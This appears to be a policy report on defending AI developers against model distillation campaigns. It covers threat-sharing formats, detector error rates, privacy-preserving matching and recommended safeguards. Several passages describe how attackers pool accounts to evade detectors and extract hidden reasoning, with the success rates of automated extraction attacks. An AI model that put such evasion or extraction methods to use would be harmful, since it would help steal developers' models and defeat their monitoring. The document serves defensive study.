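Some American criticism concerned double standards more than the facts. CyberScoop noted that American developers are themselves being sued for training on copyrighted work. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* pointed out that xAI had also distilled OpenAI's models. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reported that American technology companies disagreed about the issue.

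### From secret intelligence to a public report

An agency that has intelligence about a campaign must first decide what it can reveal without exposing how it knows. Normally only the agency that classified the information can declassify it. Often it keeps the original classified and writes a version that can be shared more widely, as the Treasury does for banks. Intelligence staff call this sanitising. They call the shareable text a "tearline", as if it were torn off the bottom of the secret report.

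Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which an engineer at a Chinese developer lists 80 Claude accounts. The NSA's secret report would include the engineer's name, the full message and how the agency obtained it. A private warning to Anthropic might include only the 80 account identifiers. A public advisory might mention only that Chinese companies pool accounts, which would protect the source, but Anthropic would not learn from it which accounts to investigate.

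Even the private warning carries a risk, because if Anthropic closes exactly those 80 accounts the same afternoon, the engineer may realise that someone has read the message. The NSA could instead describe a pattern and let Anthropic find the accounts in its own records. Anthropic could then close them along with others and share its own evidence more freely. This takes longer, and the distillation may continue in the meantime.

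The sender of a report can use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. All the examples in the table except the last are illustrative.

| Mark | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people to whom the sender gives it | The suspect in a live investigation |
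| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A payment hash that links 40 accounts |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | A warning about stolen API keys |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A new way of extracting hidden reasoning |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The September advisory |

The difference between the two amber marks matters for distillation because TLP:AMBER lets a recipient share information with its clients, and a cloud provider's clients may include the suspected reseller. A developer sharing a payment hash should therefore normally choose AMBER+STRICT. The marks are instructions from the sender and have no legal force of their own. They also do not replace government classification, so marking a secret document TLP:CLEAR does not declassify it.

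Agencies may use TLP:CLEAR when information carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, according to the notice in CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Attacks*. Information marked this way is easy to circulate. Two days after the agencies published the distillation advisory, WaterISAC, the water sector's threat-sharing centre, passed it on in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), even though few water companies have an AI model to protect.

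### Between April and September

The agencies published their advisory 138 days after the White House promised to share information. Three agencies had to agree on the text and protect their sources, so some delay was reasonable. But the White House said in April that it already had information about the campaigns, and a distiller can collect millions of outputs in far less time.

The government may have warned developers privately in the meantime. In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced new partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced American AI from global threats. This was an offer, and it does not show that the government told any developer who was behind an anonymous account. Some details in the advisory match Anthropic's disclosures, which shows that information moved from industry to government, though perhaps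 only because officials read what Anthropic had published.

How well the government kept its promise depends heavily on whether it warned the companies privately. A warning from the NSA in January about StepFun's pooled accounts might have let Anthropic and OpenAI stop part of the campaign. If the companies first learned of the accounts from the advisory, they were reading about activity that the agencies date to early 2026 at the latest.

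## Writing a report that another company can use

If Anthropic tells Google only that 40 Anthropic accounts look like distillers, Google can't find the same people among its own customers or judge whether Anthropic is right. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, points out that a single prompt doesn't reveal a distiller. A useful report therefore describes a pattern across many requests, in enough detail for the recipient to look for it and decide how far to trust a match.

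### What to put in the record

Here is how Anthropic might write up those 40 accounts, with illustrative values.

| Part of the record | Example | What Google can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A payment hash shared by 40 accounts whose prompts all ask the model to grade medical answers | Search its own records |
| Time window | 3 to 17 November 2026 | Limit the search to those weeks |
| Confidence | 95% that one operator runs the accounts, 70% that it is distilling, no view on who it is | Decide how much of an analyst's time to spend |
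| How Anthropic saw it | A billing check found the card, then an analyst read 200 prompts | Judge whether its own evidence is independent |
| Expiry | 17 December 2026 | Stop flagging new accounts that match |
| Permitted use | Investigators only, and no closing accounts on this evidence alone | Keep the record away from sales and product staff |

If a report gives a single confidence figure, readers can't tell whether it applies to the claim that the accounts belong together or to the claim about who runs them. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Google could repeat the roadmap comparison, but it could not check the metadata unless Anthropic shared some of it.

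Names also cause trouble, because other developers will have their own labels for the groups they track. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic calls the actors it tracks "Generative Threat Groups" and hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns. A record should therefore list the evidence that defines a group as well as its name.

Each record should cover a campaign rather than an account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day, for violations of every kind. A competitor that received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them.

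### Signs that expire and methods that last

Account identifiers go out of date fastest. Anthropic found that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and an identifier from Claude won't match anything in Google's records. A network address or payment card may last longer, until the operator switches to another. The operator's methods, such as spreading one set of prompts over many accounts, can outlast all of these.

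Old indicators still have some use. *CISA Warns of New Threats Targeting US Industrial Sector* describes a May 2025 advisory about LummaC2, a program that steals information from infected computers. The advisory's indicators date back to November 2023. A company could search its old logs for an address from 2023 to find out whether it had been infected, but blocking that address in 2025 might cut off somebody who had only just started using it. A distillation record therefore needs one set of dates for searching old logs and a separate date after which nobody should act on new matches.

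Methods are harder to use than indicators, because the recipient has to write its own search and will find more innocent customers. Advisories about hacking often include both. For example, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) sets out the group's methods, infrastructure and indicators, unlike the September advisory on distillation.

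Wording that a campaign repeats in its prompts can be a precise and fairly durable indicator. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic in September, that used more than 3,500 accounts to make more than 151 million exchanges in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts by a fixed prompt they all used. Another developer could have searched for that prompt without knowing anything about the accounts. But an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so the exact wording needs as much protection as a payment hash.

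### STIX and what it lacks

Developers can record much of this information in STIX, an existing file format that CISA's automated exchange uses. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), from OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, requires every indicator to have a pattern to search for, the language the pattern is written in and a start date. The end date, the description and a confidence score from 0 to 100 are optional.

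The standard makes it easy to write a poor record because the end date and confidence level are optional. The example in OASIS's *Using Marking Definitions* describes one network address as malicious, with a start date and a TLP:AMBER mark but no end date. An indicator without an end date has no time limit under the standard, so a security tool could keep blocking the address for years. An exchange for reports of distillation should require both fields.

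| What a distillation record needs | What STIX offers |
|---|---|
| Network address | Standard fields |
| Account identifier, creation date and last login | Standard fields |
| Payment hash | Nothing specific |
| Prompt wording | Nothing specific |
| Tokens the attacker collected | Nothing specific |
| The detector's false-alarm rate | Only a general confidence score |
| Handling instructions | TLP white, green, amber and red, but not AMBER+STRICT |

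Users can add the missing fields through an extension. But a recipient's software may ignore an extension it doesn't recognise, or reject the whole record, so the developers would have to agree on one version. If OpenAI and Google each invented a field for payment hashes, each company's software might be unable to read the other's.

STIX also lets the sender mark each field separately, so Anthropic could let a routing service see the general method but reserve the payment hash for investigators at other developers. The company can stay anonymous by leaving out the creator's identity. If CISA removes some fields before passing the record on, it has to give the new version its own identifier, and should link it to the original to help analysts avoid counting one report twice.

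Corrections need careful planning, because the 40 accounts might turn out to belong to, say, a hospital that was testing the model. Anthropic can permanently revoke its own record, but only CISA can revoke the version it edited. The standard also lets recipients decide what to do about revoked data, so the exchange's own rules should require them to review any account they closed because of that data.

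Recipients can answer in the same format. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes tests for sharing sightings and opinions, so Google could report that it had found the same card or that it disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

### What a flag is worth

The confidence score is easy to get badly wrong. Take a developer with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are distilling. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but it produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are distilling:

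900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

Honest customers outnumber distillers by 999 to 1, so even if the detector wrongly flags only a small share of them, false flags will far outnumber correct ones. If the developer entered 90 as its confidence because the detector catches 90% of distillers, it would overstate the chance that each flag is correct about elevenfold.

The developer also has to define its false-positive rate. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If 0.1% is the share of honest customers flagged, the same example gives 999 false flags, and about 47% of flags are correct. If it is the share of bans that hit honest customers, 99.9% of bans are correct.

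A second developer can help rule out many false flags. If all the customers use both services, both detectors have the original error rates, and their errors are independent, then counting only the customers that both developers flag leaves 810 distillers and about 100 honest customers. About 89% of these flags are correct, but the developers miss 190 distillers instead of 100.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a heavy legitimate user will probably look suspicious to both companies. The next table shows how the results change as the companies' mistakes overlap more, still assuming that the second company catches 90% of the distillers the first one found.

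| Chance that the second developer repeats a false flag | False flags left | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 999 | 45% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 14% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 7.5% |

In the last row the second check does harm, because it loses 90 distillers and clears nobody.

A company that compares AI models for a living could come close to this, because it sends every developer the same test questions. Khilar simulated customers who worked through a standard maths test from three or ten accounts. They set off one detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. Two developers that run similar prompt detectors will therefore gain less from sharing reports than the independent example suggests. If Anthropic flagged a customer's prompts, Google would add more by checking payment details or network origins than by running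 a similar check on the prompts.

### Matching customers without exchanging lists

Two developers can compare flags only if they know the flags concern the same customer. They could find out by exchanging lists of names, but each would be giving its customers' details to a competitor.

Keyed hashes, which let two companies match a payment card without exchanging its number, also work for email addresses. When the companies compare their hashes, each learns how many entries the other has and which ones match its own. The secret key they share protects the entries from outsiders, but not from the other company. Google could hash any email address and see whether Anthropic had flagged it. It could also try every possible card number from a particular bank. A neutral organisation could hold the key and do the comparison instead, if both companies trusted it.

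Private set intersection removes the need for a shared key. One common version works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. Suppose both companies have flagged the same card, and a public formula turns its number into 2.

1. Anthropic raises 2 to its secret power, 3, and sends Google the result, 8.
2. Google raises 8 to its own secret power, 5, and sends back 32,768.
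3. Google also raises its own entry, 2, to the power of 5 and sends Anthropic the result, 32.
4. Anthropic raises 32 to the power of 3 and gets 32,768 again, so it knows that both lists contain the card.

Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. In this version, Anthropic learns which of its entries match, and each company learns the length of the other's list. Other versions reveal only the number of matches. Neither company can test guesses on its own afterwards, because it would need the other's secret. Either could still add guesses to its list beforehand, so the companies should limit the length of the lists and let an auditor check that the entries come from flagged accounts.

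Both methods find a match only if the customer gave the two companies exactly the same detail, since even a different spelling produces a completely different hash. A distiller who uses a new email address and card for each service will never be matched. A stolen identity may produce a match that leads investigators to the victim.

Honest customers mostly give the same real details everywhere, so distillers' false identities reduce the correct matches but not the mistaken ones. In the example with independent errors, suppose only 30% of the distillers reuse a detail. The two developers then match 243 distillers and the same 100 honest customers. About 71% of the matches are correct, but 757 of the 1,000 distillers are missed. If the second developer instead repeats 10% of the first developer's false flags, only about 20% of the matches are correct.

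Payment cards, phone numbers and devices are more useful than email addresses for matching accounts because they cost more to replace. Developers can also compare what the accounts do, which doesn't depend on anyone's identity.

### Finding campaigns in the traffic

Older detectors check one account at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two of them, PRADA and SEAT, are based on the assumption that an attacker's account contains the whole operation, which is untrue when a campaign uses thousands of accounts. A newer approach compares the topics in a batch of traffic with those in ordinary traffic. According to *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post by Didit, which sells identity checks, a June 2026 test of this approach caught every batch that contained only attackers' queries, with false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary queries.

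Detection is much harder in mixed traffic. In Khilar's October experiments, this kind of test caught an easy campaign in 60% of weeks and raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks without a campaign.

Khilar used a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each internet address as an account, and added 50 simulated attackers. The attackers together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical user. The software looked for groups of accounts whose topics differed from ordinary traffic in the same way. Khilar then stopped changing the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks.

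| Simulated campaign | Weeks in which the most robust detector caught it |
|---|---|
| Prompts from a maths dataset | 100% |
| Half maths prompts, half ordinary users' prompts | 50 to 96% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 3 to 4% |

The false alarm rate was at most about 2%. A small student model gained 10.4 points on a maths test from 3,000 queries in the easily detected campaign, but at most 4.4 points from any campaign that escaped every detector. It is encouraging that evasion reduced the gain, but this result comes from one student model and one test, and the answers came from datasets rather than a live teacher model.

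The attackers were also unrealistically easy to find, because they made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each sample. Fifty attackers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no detector that worked reliably at 2.5% or below. When a campaign started slowly, the detector learned to treat the attackers as normal, and its detection rate fell from 98% to 32%.

Resellers that forward requests from real users may be impossible to find this way. Khilar cites one that sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, about six per account per day.

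The best result for information sharing came when the detector was given 30% of a campaign's accounts to start with. It then found 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although Khilar also gave it the campaign's size and a favourable threshold. A payment hash from another developer could identify those first accounts. Even if Google matched only a dozen, it might be able to find most of the others from their prompts.

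Khilar's November paper tries to identify a campaign's accounts from timing alone. If eight programs share 40 API keys and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, no more than eight keys are ever busy at once, and the keys take turns. Independent customers don't coordinate like this. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the software ranked the remaining accounts within 20 minutes. For several common ways of sharing keys, it placed a campaign account above an unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time. The tests included traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts on a working service.

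An honest company that spreads its work over several keys produces the same pattern, so timing can show that accounts share software but not why they share it. Attackers can avoid detection by giving each program its own key, although this cut their output to between 55% and 61% when usage limits were tight and they could run few requests at once. One independent researcher wrote both papers, so other teams should repeat the tests. Khilar has made that easier by publishing the code and a record of the predictions that failed.

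### Testing the copied model

Other research starts with the suspected copy. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained two sets of comparison models, one on a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and calculated how unusual that score would be for a model trained independently.

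The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about 2% of independent models. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion, both tiny by commercial standards. A real developer may also mix outputs from several teachers with its own data and with AI-written text from the internet. The 2% error rate would be informative only if the comparison models were trained on the same mixture.

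Other methods look for traces of particular training examples. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than text it hasn't seen, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this to check whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the training questions instead. In a comparison of 20 questions from a distilled model's training data with 20 others, the model chose more of its words with near certainty when answering the ones it had been trained on.

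If Anthropic has the prompts from a suspicious campaign, it could test whether a Chinese model assigns higher probabilities to the words in those prompts than to the words in similar questions that nobody sent to Claude. This could link the accounts that sent the prompts to a suspected copy. A clear difference would be better evidence of copying than the number of exchanges. It wouldn't prove much if the prompts came from a public dataset, because the developer could have trained on them without using Claude. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish many of their models, so outsiders can measure these probabilities.

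### What researchers need from developers

Researchers most need to know how honest customers behave. Khilar's conversations came from a consumer chatbot, but distillers often use an API, where businesses also send thousands of similar requests. A developer could run Khilar's published script on its own logs and release only the summary figures, without sharing any prompts. Those figures would show how often honest customers behave like a coordinated group.

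Companies testing a detector also need cases in which someone knows which accounts are distilling the model. If a developer labels accounts as distillers because its own classifier flagged them, a new detector can score well by repeating the classifier's mistakes. An exercise run with the developer's consent would be more reliable. A university could distil a model through 50 accounts while the team running the detector tried to find them without knowing which they were.

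To test suspected copies, researchers need the original model's outputs, including reasoning that developers usually hide from customers. Developers have good reason not to hand this over, but they could run the researchers' code themselves and return the scores.

A test of a defence needs a realistic attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers by how many queries they can make, how much other data they have and how they use the API. It shows that the same defence can look effective or ineffective depending on these assumptions. Developers could supply the number of queries and the type of access from real campaigns. They will rarely know what other data the attacker had, so researchers would have to test a range of possibilities.

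## Turning shared reports into recommended defences

A report on 40 suspicious accounts helps other developers find one campaign, but guidance has to help them with campaigns nobody has seen yet. Whoever writes the guidance, whether the Commerce Department under the duty in the Model Theft Bill or a private group like the Frontier Model Forum, should first collect enough cases to see what they have in common. The writers can then propose a measure, test it and work out how much it would burden ordinary users. They also have to decide how much to publish, because distillers will read public guidance too.

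### From cases to a tested measure

The campaign that OpenAI blamed mainly on people linked to Moonshot began on 1 July 2026 with a small number of requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests to try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then found similar activity from 15,000 users, and that the company says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July.

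The peak averaged about four requests per user over two days, so someone who knew only this case might conclude that usage limits are pointless. They might think limits were useful if they knew only about Moonshot's earlier campaign against Anthropic, in which hundreds of accounts made 3.4 million exchanges. Guidance based on one developer's experience could easily be wrong for the others.

It is also hard to tell from a single case which defence worked. OpenAI closed the accounts, tightened its registration checks, expanded its monitoring and fixed a weakness in how it protected the hidden reasoning, and any of these steps might have stopped the campaign.

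A trial could test one measure on its own. For example, OpenAI could add an identity check for a random half of the people who try to sign up, say 10,000 out of 20,000.

| | Honest customers who finish signing up | False accounts that OpenAI later bans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 9,800 | 200 |
| With the check | 9,300 | 80 |

The check keeps out 120 false accounts but loses 500 honest customers, or about four for every false account kept out. OpenAI might accept that for its most capable model but not for a cheap one. Both totals leave out false accounts that OpenAI never detects, so the trial could fail to show that the check only stops clumsy attackers. Even so, these figures would be much more useful to a smaller company than general advice to verify identities.

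### Checking who the customer is

Help Net Security reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend stronger identity verification for accounts. A developer might ask for an official document, a company registration or a phone number. Such checks make each false account more expensive to set up and give the developer another detail to compare with other companies' records.

How well identity checks work depends on how quickly the developer finds the false accounts that pass them. If a borrowed identity costs $10, an attacker could replace all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure for $240,000, which is little for a company training a leading model. But OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At 10,000 a week, replacing them would cost the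 attackers a combined $5.2 million a year, which might deter a small reseller but probably not a large developer.

These checks delay honest people and reduce their privacy, and some of them don't have the documents a developer accepts. The developer also holds identity records that somebody could steal. These problems are at least visible, so a customer whom the developer wrongly rejects can complain or send another document.

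### Subscriptions that behave like companies

The NSA, CISA and FBI say teams of programmers at Chinese companies share single subscriptions. A subscription's flat price is based on one person's likely use, so a team that shares one gets far more than it pays for. According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with enterprise-scale use, rather than a fixed limit.

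A daily limit on exchanges per subscription would mainly make distillation more expensive. Suppose an attacker wants a million exchanges in a 30-day month and each subscription costs $200. With a limit of 200 exchanges a day, the attacker needs 167 subscriptions, which cost $33,400. With a limit of 50 a day, the attacker needs 667 subscriptions, which cost $133,400. Neither limit would have affected the average user in the July peak.

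The stricter limit would also interrupt programmers who leave an AI agent working overnight. Monitoring lets the developer contact a heavy user first and offer a business account with a proper identity check. Honest customers might resent the higher price, but they would know what had happened and could keep working. A distiller might also accept the offer, but the developer would then at least have a company name to investigate.

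### Changing the answers

The agencies also want developers to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, so the answers are less useful for training. Help Net Security lists four ways to do this: varying the responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct information by different reasoning paths, and making the style inconsistent.

For example, a model can work out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 or as 425 − 17. Both give 408, so switching between them doesn't affect a user who only wants the answer. The switching is meant to make it harder for a student model to learn from the teacher model. It isn't obvious that this works, because the student might learn more from two valid methods than from one.

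Limiting how deeply a model reasons is more likely than hiding some of its reasoning steps to hurt a student model trained on its outputs, but it can also hurt customers. Hiding steps leaves the answer unchanged, while reducing the reasoning may make it wrong. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then use that wrong answer in a contract or a piece of software.

The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled random noise to the model's outputs. More noise makes the model harder to copy but also less accurate. Help Net Security reports that developers can combine the noise with usage limits and monitoring.

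### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, provides some of the most relevant evidence on hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to know how much more a student model learns about cybersecurity when it sees the teacher's exact reasoning. It was also concerned that a student could learn skills useful for attacks from harmless answers about coding and defending systems. If so, refusing dangerous requests is not enough to keep those skills from someone copying the model.

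OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student model. One version learned from what customers normally see: the teacher model's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of software tools. Another also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, the full record of its intermediate steps. The training tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

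| Stage | Result on cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's examples | The student with exact reasoning generally did better |
| After further reinforcement learning | It stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less |

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results partly support this, but they also suggest that a company able to do its own reinforcement learning can make up for much of the missing reasoning. The companies the agencies accuse can do this. Hiding the reasoning therefore looks more useful against copiers with little money for further training, although the best-equipped copiers might still benefit from the reasoning traces when they run the student model with a lot of computing power.

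The study compares two kinds of distillation, so it measures the extra value of the exact reasoning, not the value of distillation as a whole. It supports hiding the reasoning from all customers but provides little evidence for changing the style or path of answers given to suspected accounts.

### OpenAI's test of its own safeguards

OpenAI also ran its own test of whether attackers could still get at the hidden reasoning. Six attacker models generated automated attacks that adapted to the target model's responses. OKdiario reports two sets of results.

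| Reasoning that the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figures are average success rates. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is a factor of 270, but an attacker will choose whichever route works best. If both kinds of reasoning are equally useful, the attacker's best rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60. At 0.9%, 10,000 attempts would still succeed about 90 times. That is far too few for most training purposes, and OpenAI would have 10,000 chances to detect the attack.

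OpenAI had an interest in a good result and knew how its own defences worked. It also changed both the model and the safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI says it is adding some of the improvements to the older GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test on that model would help separate the two effects.

An outside test would be more convincing because other people would think of different attacks. Toner describes a suitable arrangement, in which a neutral auditor works inside a company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor could publish the success rates without revealing the attacks. The auditor should also measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest requests. One of OpenAI's fixes after the July campaign detects and holds back text that might expose hidden reasoning, and a false alarm could leave a customer waiting for an answer.

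Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already told reporters on 23 July that technology could help solve the problem. The July campaign surged the next day. OpenAI's results since then support his optimism about protecting hidden reasoning, but attackers can still collect the answers that customers see.

### Sending suspects to a weaker model

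The agencies advise that developers can also send suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. The attacker's model then learns from worse answers, and the developer spends less on producing them. If the developer announced the change, the attacker could immediately move to another account.

The accused companies already test the quality of the answers they get, so a well-organised distiller may notice a weaker model sooner than an honest customer, who has no reason to suspect one. A programmer given the weaker model might spend days looking for mistakes in their own instructions.

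In the earlier example, where a detector flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, the developer would secretly give a worse product to about eleven honest customers for every distiller. Most of those customers would not know that anything had changed, so few would complain, and the developer might conclude that its detector was accurate.

A fairer version would use the covert downgrade only for cases that a person has reviewed and confirmed. For weaker suspicions, the developer could ask for identification or openly slow the account down. Some distillers would realise they were under suspicion and leave, but the developer would stop losing outputs to those accounts and would do much less harm to honest customers.

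### Comparing activity across providers

To correlate suspicious activity across providers, companies can compare network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns, according to Help Net Security.

In July, OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services, and it says it shares indicators with other model providers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also gave its findings on the campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government information-sharing channels. This shows that the companies can cooperate, but nobody can say how much the sharing helped until other developers report what they found in their own records.

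Sharing also makes the other defences more consistent. OpenAI is working to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own services. If it strengthened protections only on its own API, attackers could collect the same model's answers through a partner with weaker checks.

A mistaken suspicion can spread in the same way. The risk is worse when companies combine sharing with covert downgrades, because a start-up might get poor answers from three developers and conclude that none of their models can do the job. It couldn't appeal because it wouldn't know that its service had been downgraded. An exchange should therefore ban members from altering or downgrading service based only on another company's report.

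### Honesty towards customers and researchers

TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are reportedly* describes the advice on altered responses as telling AI companies to make their products lie. That description is too strong for most of the methods the agencies recommend, since a correct answer in a different style is not a lie. It is fairer when a company sells someone access to a leading model and secretly gives them a weaker one.

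SecureWorld considers covert alteration a defensible security practice but points out that the agencies have now made it public. Legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their own answers are worse than they should be. A company that gets a poor result from Claude or GPT can't easily tell whether the model is bad at the task or the developer altered the answer because it suspected distillation. A developer could lose business because of this doubt even if it never alters an answer.

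A university team that tests a model for hacking skills sends many similar prompts, as a distiller does. If the developer secretly switches the team to a weaker model, the team may report that the leading model is safer than it is.

The agencies say developers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model. To do this, developers need to know who these people are, but some researchers deliberately use ordinary accounts to see what the public sees. A register of research accounts would help if it were open to small teams as well as established institutes. Developers would still have to check applicants, because a distiller could claim to be a researcher.

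Developers could be more honest with everyone else without giving up the method completely. Their terms could state that they may change the service for accounts they have confirmed as distillers. They could then tell the affected customer within, say, 30 days and offer an appeal. A distiller would find out, but the developer might already have spoiled a month of training data. A customer wrongly identified as a distiller would get an explanation and perhaps a refund.

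### Defences that stop other misuse too

In April, Toner advised the Senate Judiciary Committee to favour measures that counter other threats as well as distillation. Examples included sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Distillation is one of several ways to misuse a model through its ordinary interface, along with planning cyberattacks and running scams. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity. Some could also make American companies less competitive or divert resources from defending against threats such as break-ins and dishonest employees.

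Identity checks and cross-provider correlation do well by this standard. A criminal who uses a model to write scam messages may also need false accounts, and the same payment card might expose both activities. Changing the style of an answer does not stop scams. Protecting hidden reasoning falls in between, though OpenAI says its updated safeguards against distillation now align more closely with those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. If its staff can use the same tools for all three, the extra protection probably takes fewer people away from other work.

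Toner's advice shouldn't rule out every specialised measure. A developer should still fix a weakness that only distillers exploit if the fix doesn't inconvenience anyone else. The advice matters more when a measure needs a lot of analysts' time or affects many honest customers.

### Conversations that somebody else has saved

The account checks cannot stop a distiller from buying logs of legitimate conversations, because the distiller never needs an account. Anthropic has described a related problem. According to Xakep, it claimed in September that Moonshot's Kimi service had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as Kimi's own. Moonshot allegedly kept some of these conversations to train its model. Such a scheme would still need access to Claude, so a developer could try to find the accounts forwarding the requests, although the prompts would come from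 real people with real tasks.

Defences that apply to every customer can still make such logs less valuable. If the developer never shows the model's exact reasoning, an honest customer's log won't contain it. A developer's contracts could also forbid businesses that build apps on its model from selling users' conversations, and require them to report any theft. A business willing to break its contract could still sell the conversations, and the developer might only learn about the sale if someone found the logs for sale.

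### What to publish and what to keep within the group

Public guidance reaches small developers, cloud customers and researchers who will never join a closed exchange. It also lets outsiders point out when a measure harms honest users. But attackers can also read the guidance and adapt to it, as they can with the signs in the September advisory.

A reasonable test of a defence is whether it still works once attackers know about it. An identity check usually does, because attackers still have to produce the document the developer asks for, but a secret limit on the number of requests fails because attackers who know it can stay below it.

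| Subject | Publish | Keep within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Which accounts need them and how to appeal | Signs that a document or company is false |
| Heavy subscriptions | That the developer reviews unusual use | The exact thresholds |
| Hidden reasoning | Test results and the kind of protection that worked | Weaknesses that developers have not fixed |
| Altered answers | When developers may use them and when they must tell the customer | Which accounts get them and what changes |
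| Correlation | Which types of detail companies compare | The payment hashes and network addresses |

Publishing the rules for altered answers would do little further damage, because the agencies have already revealed the general method. It might deter some distillers, who would have to spend more time checking the answers they collect. Honest customers would at least know when a developer might alter the answers they receive.

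Weaknesses that developers can fix need to be kept secret only temporarily. In July, researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk found they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies privately, and after the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Their paper is dated 10 August, so the companies had time to respond before the public learned the details. Other developers could then check their own systems.

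An exchange could copy this procedure but include smaller developers in the private warning, since they may have the same weakness and fewer staff to find it. The exchange would need a publication deadline so that one slow company couldn't delay the others. Thresholds and detection methods can stay restricted for longer, but the group should review those restrictions every few months. If several campaigns have clearly learned to stay just below a limit, the distillers already know it, and developers have little reason to keep it from honest customers.

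## Arrangements in Europe and among allied governments

Foreign agencies and distillers can both read American guidance, but the agencies need their own sources to learn about an attack while it is still running. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents and its officials can demand information, while the United Kingdom depends on developers' cooperation. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

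### What developers owe the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading American models almost certainly qualify, and their developers must comply if they offer them in Europe.

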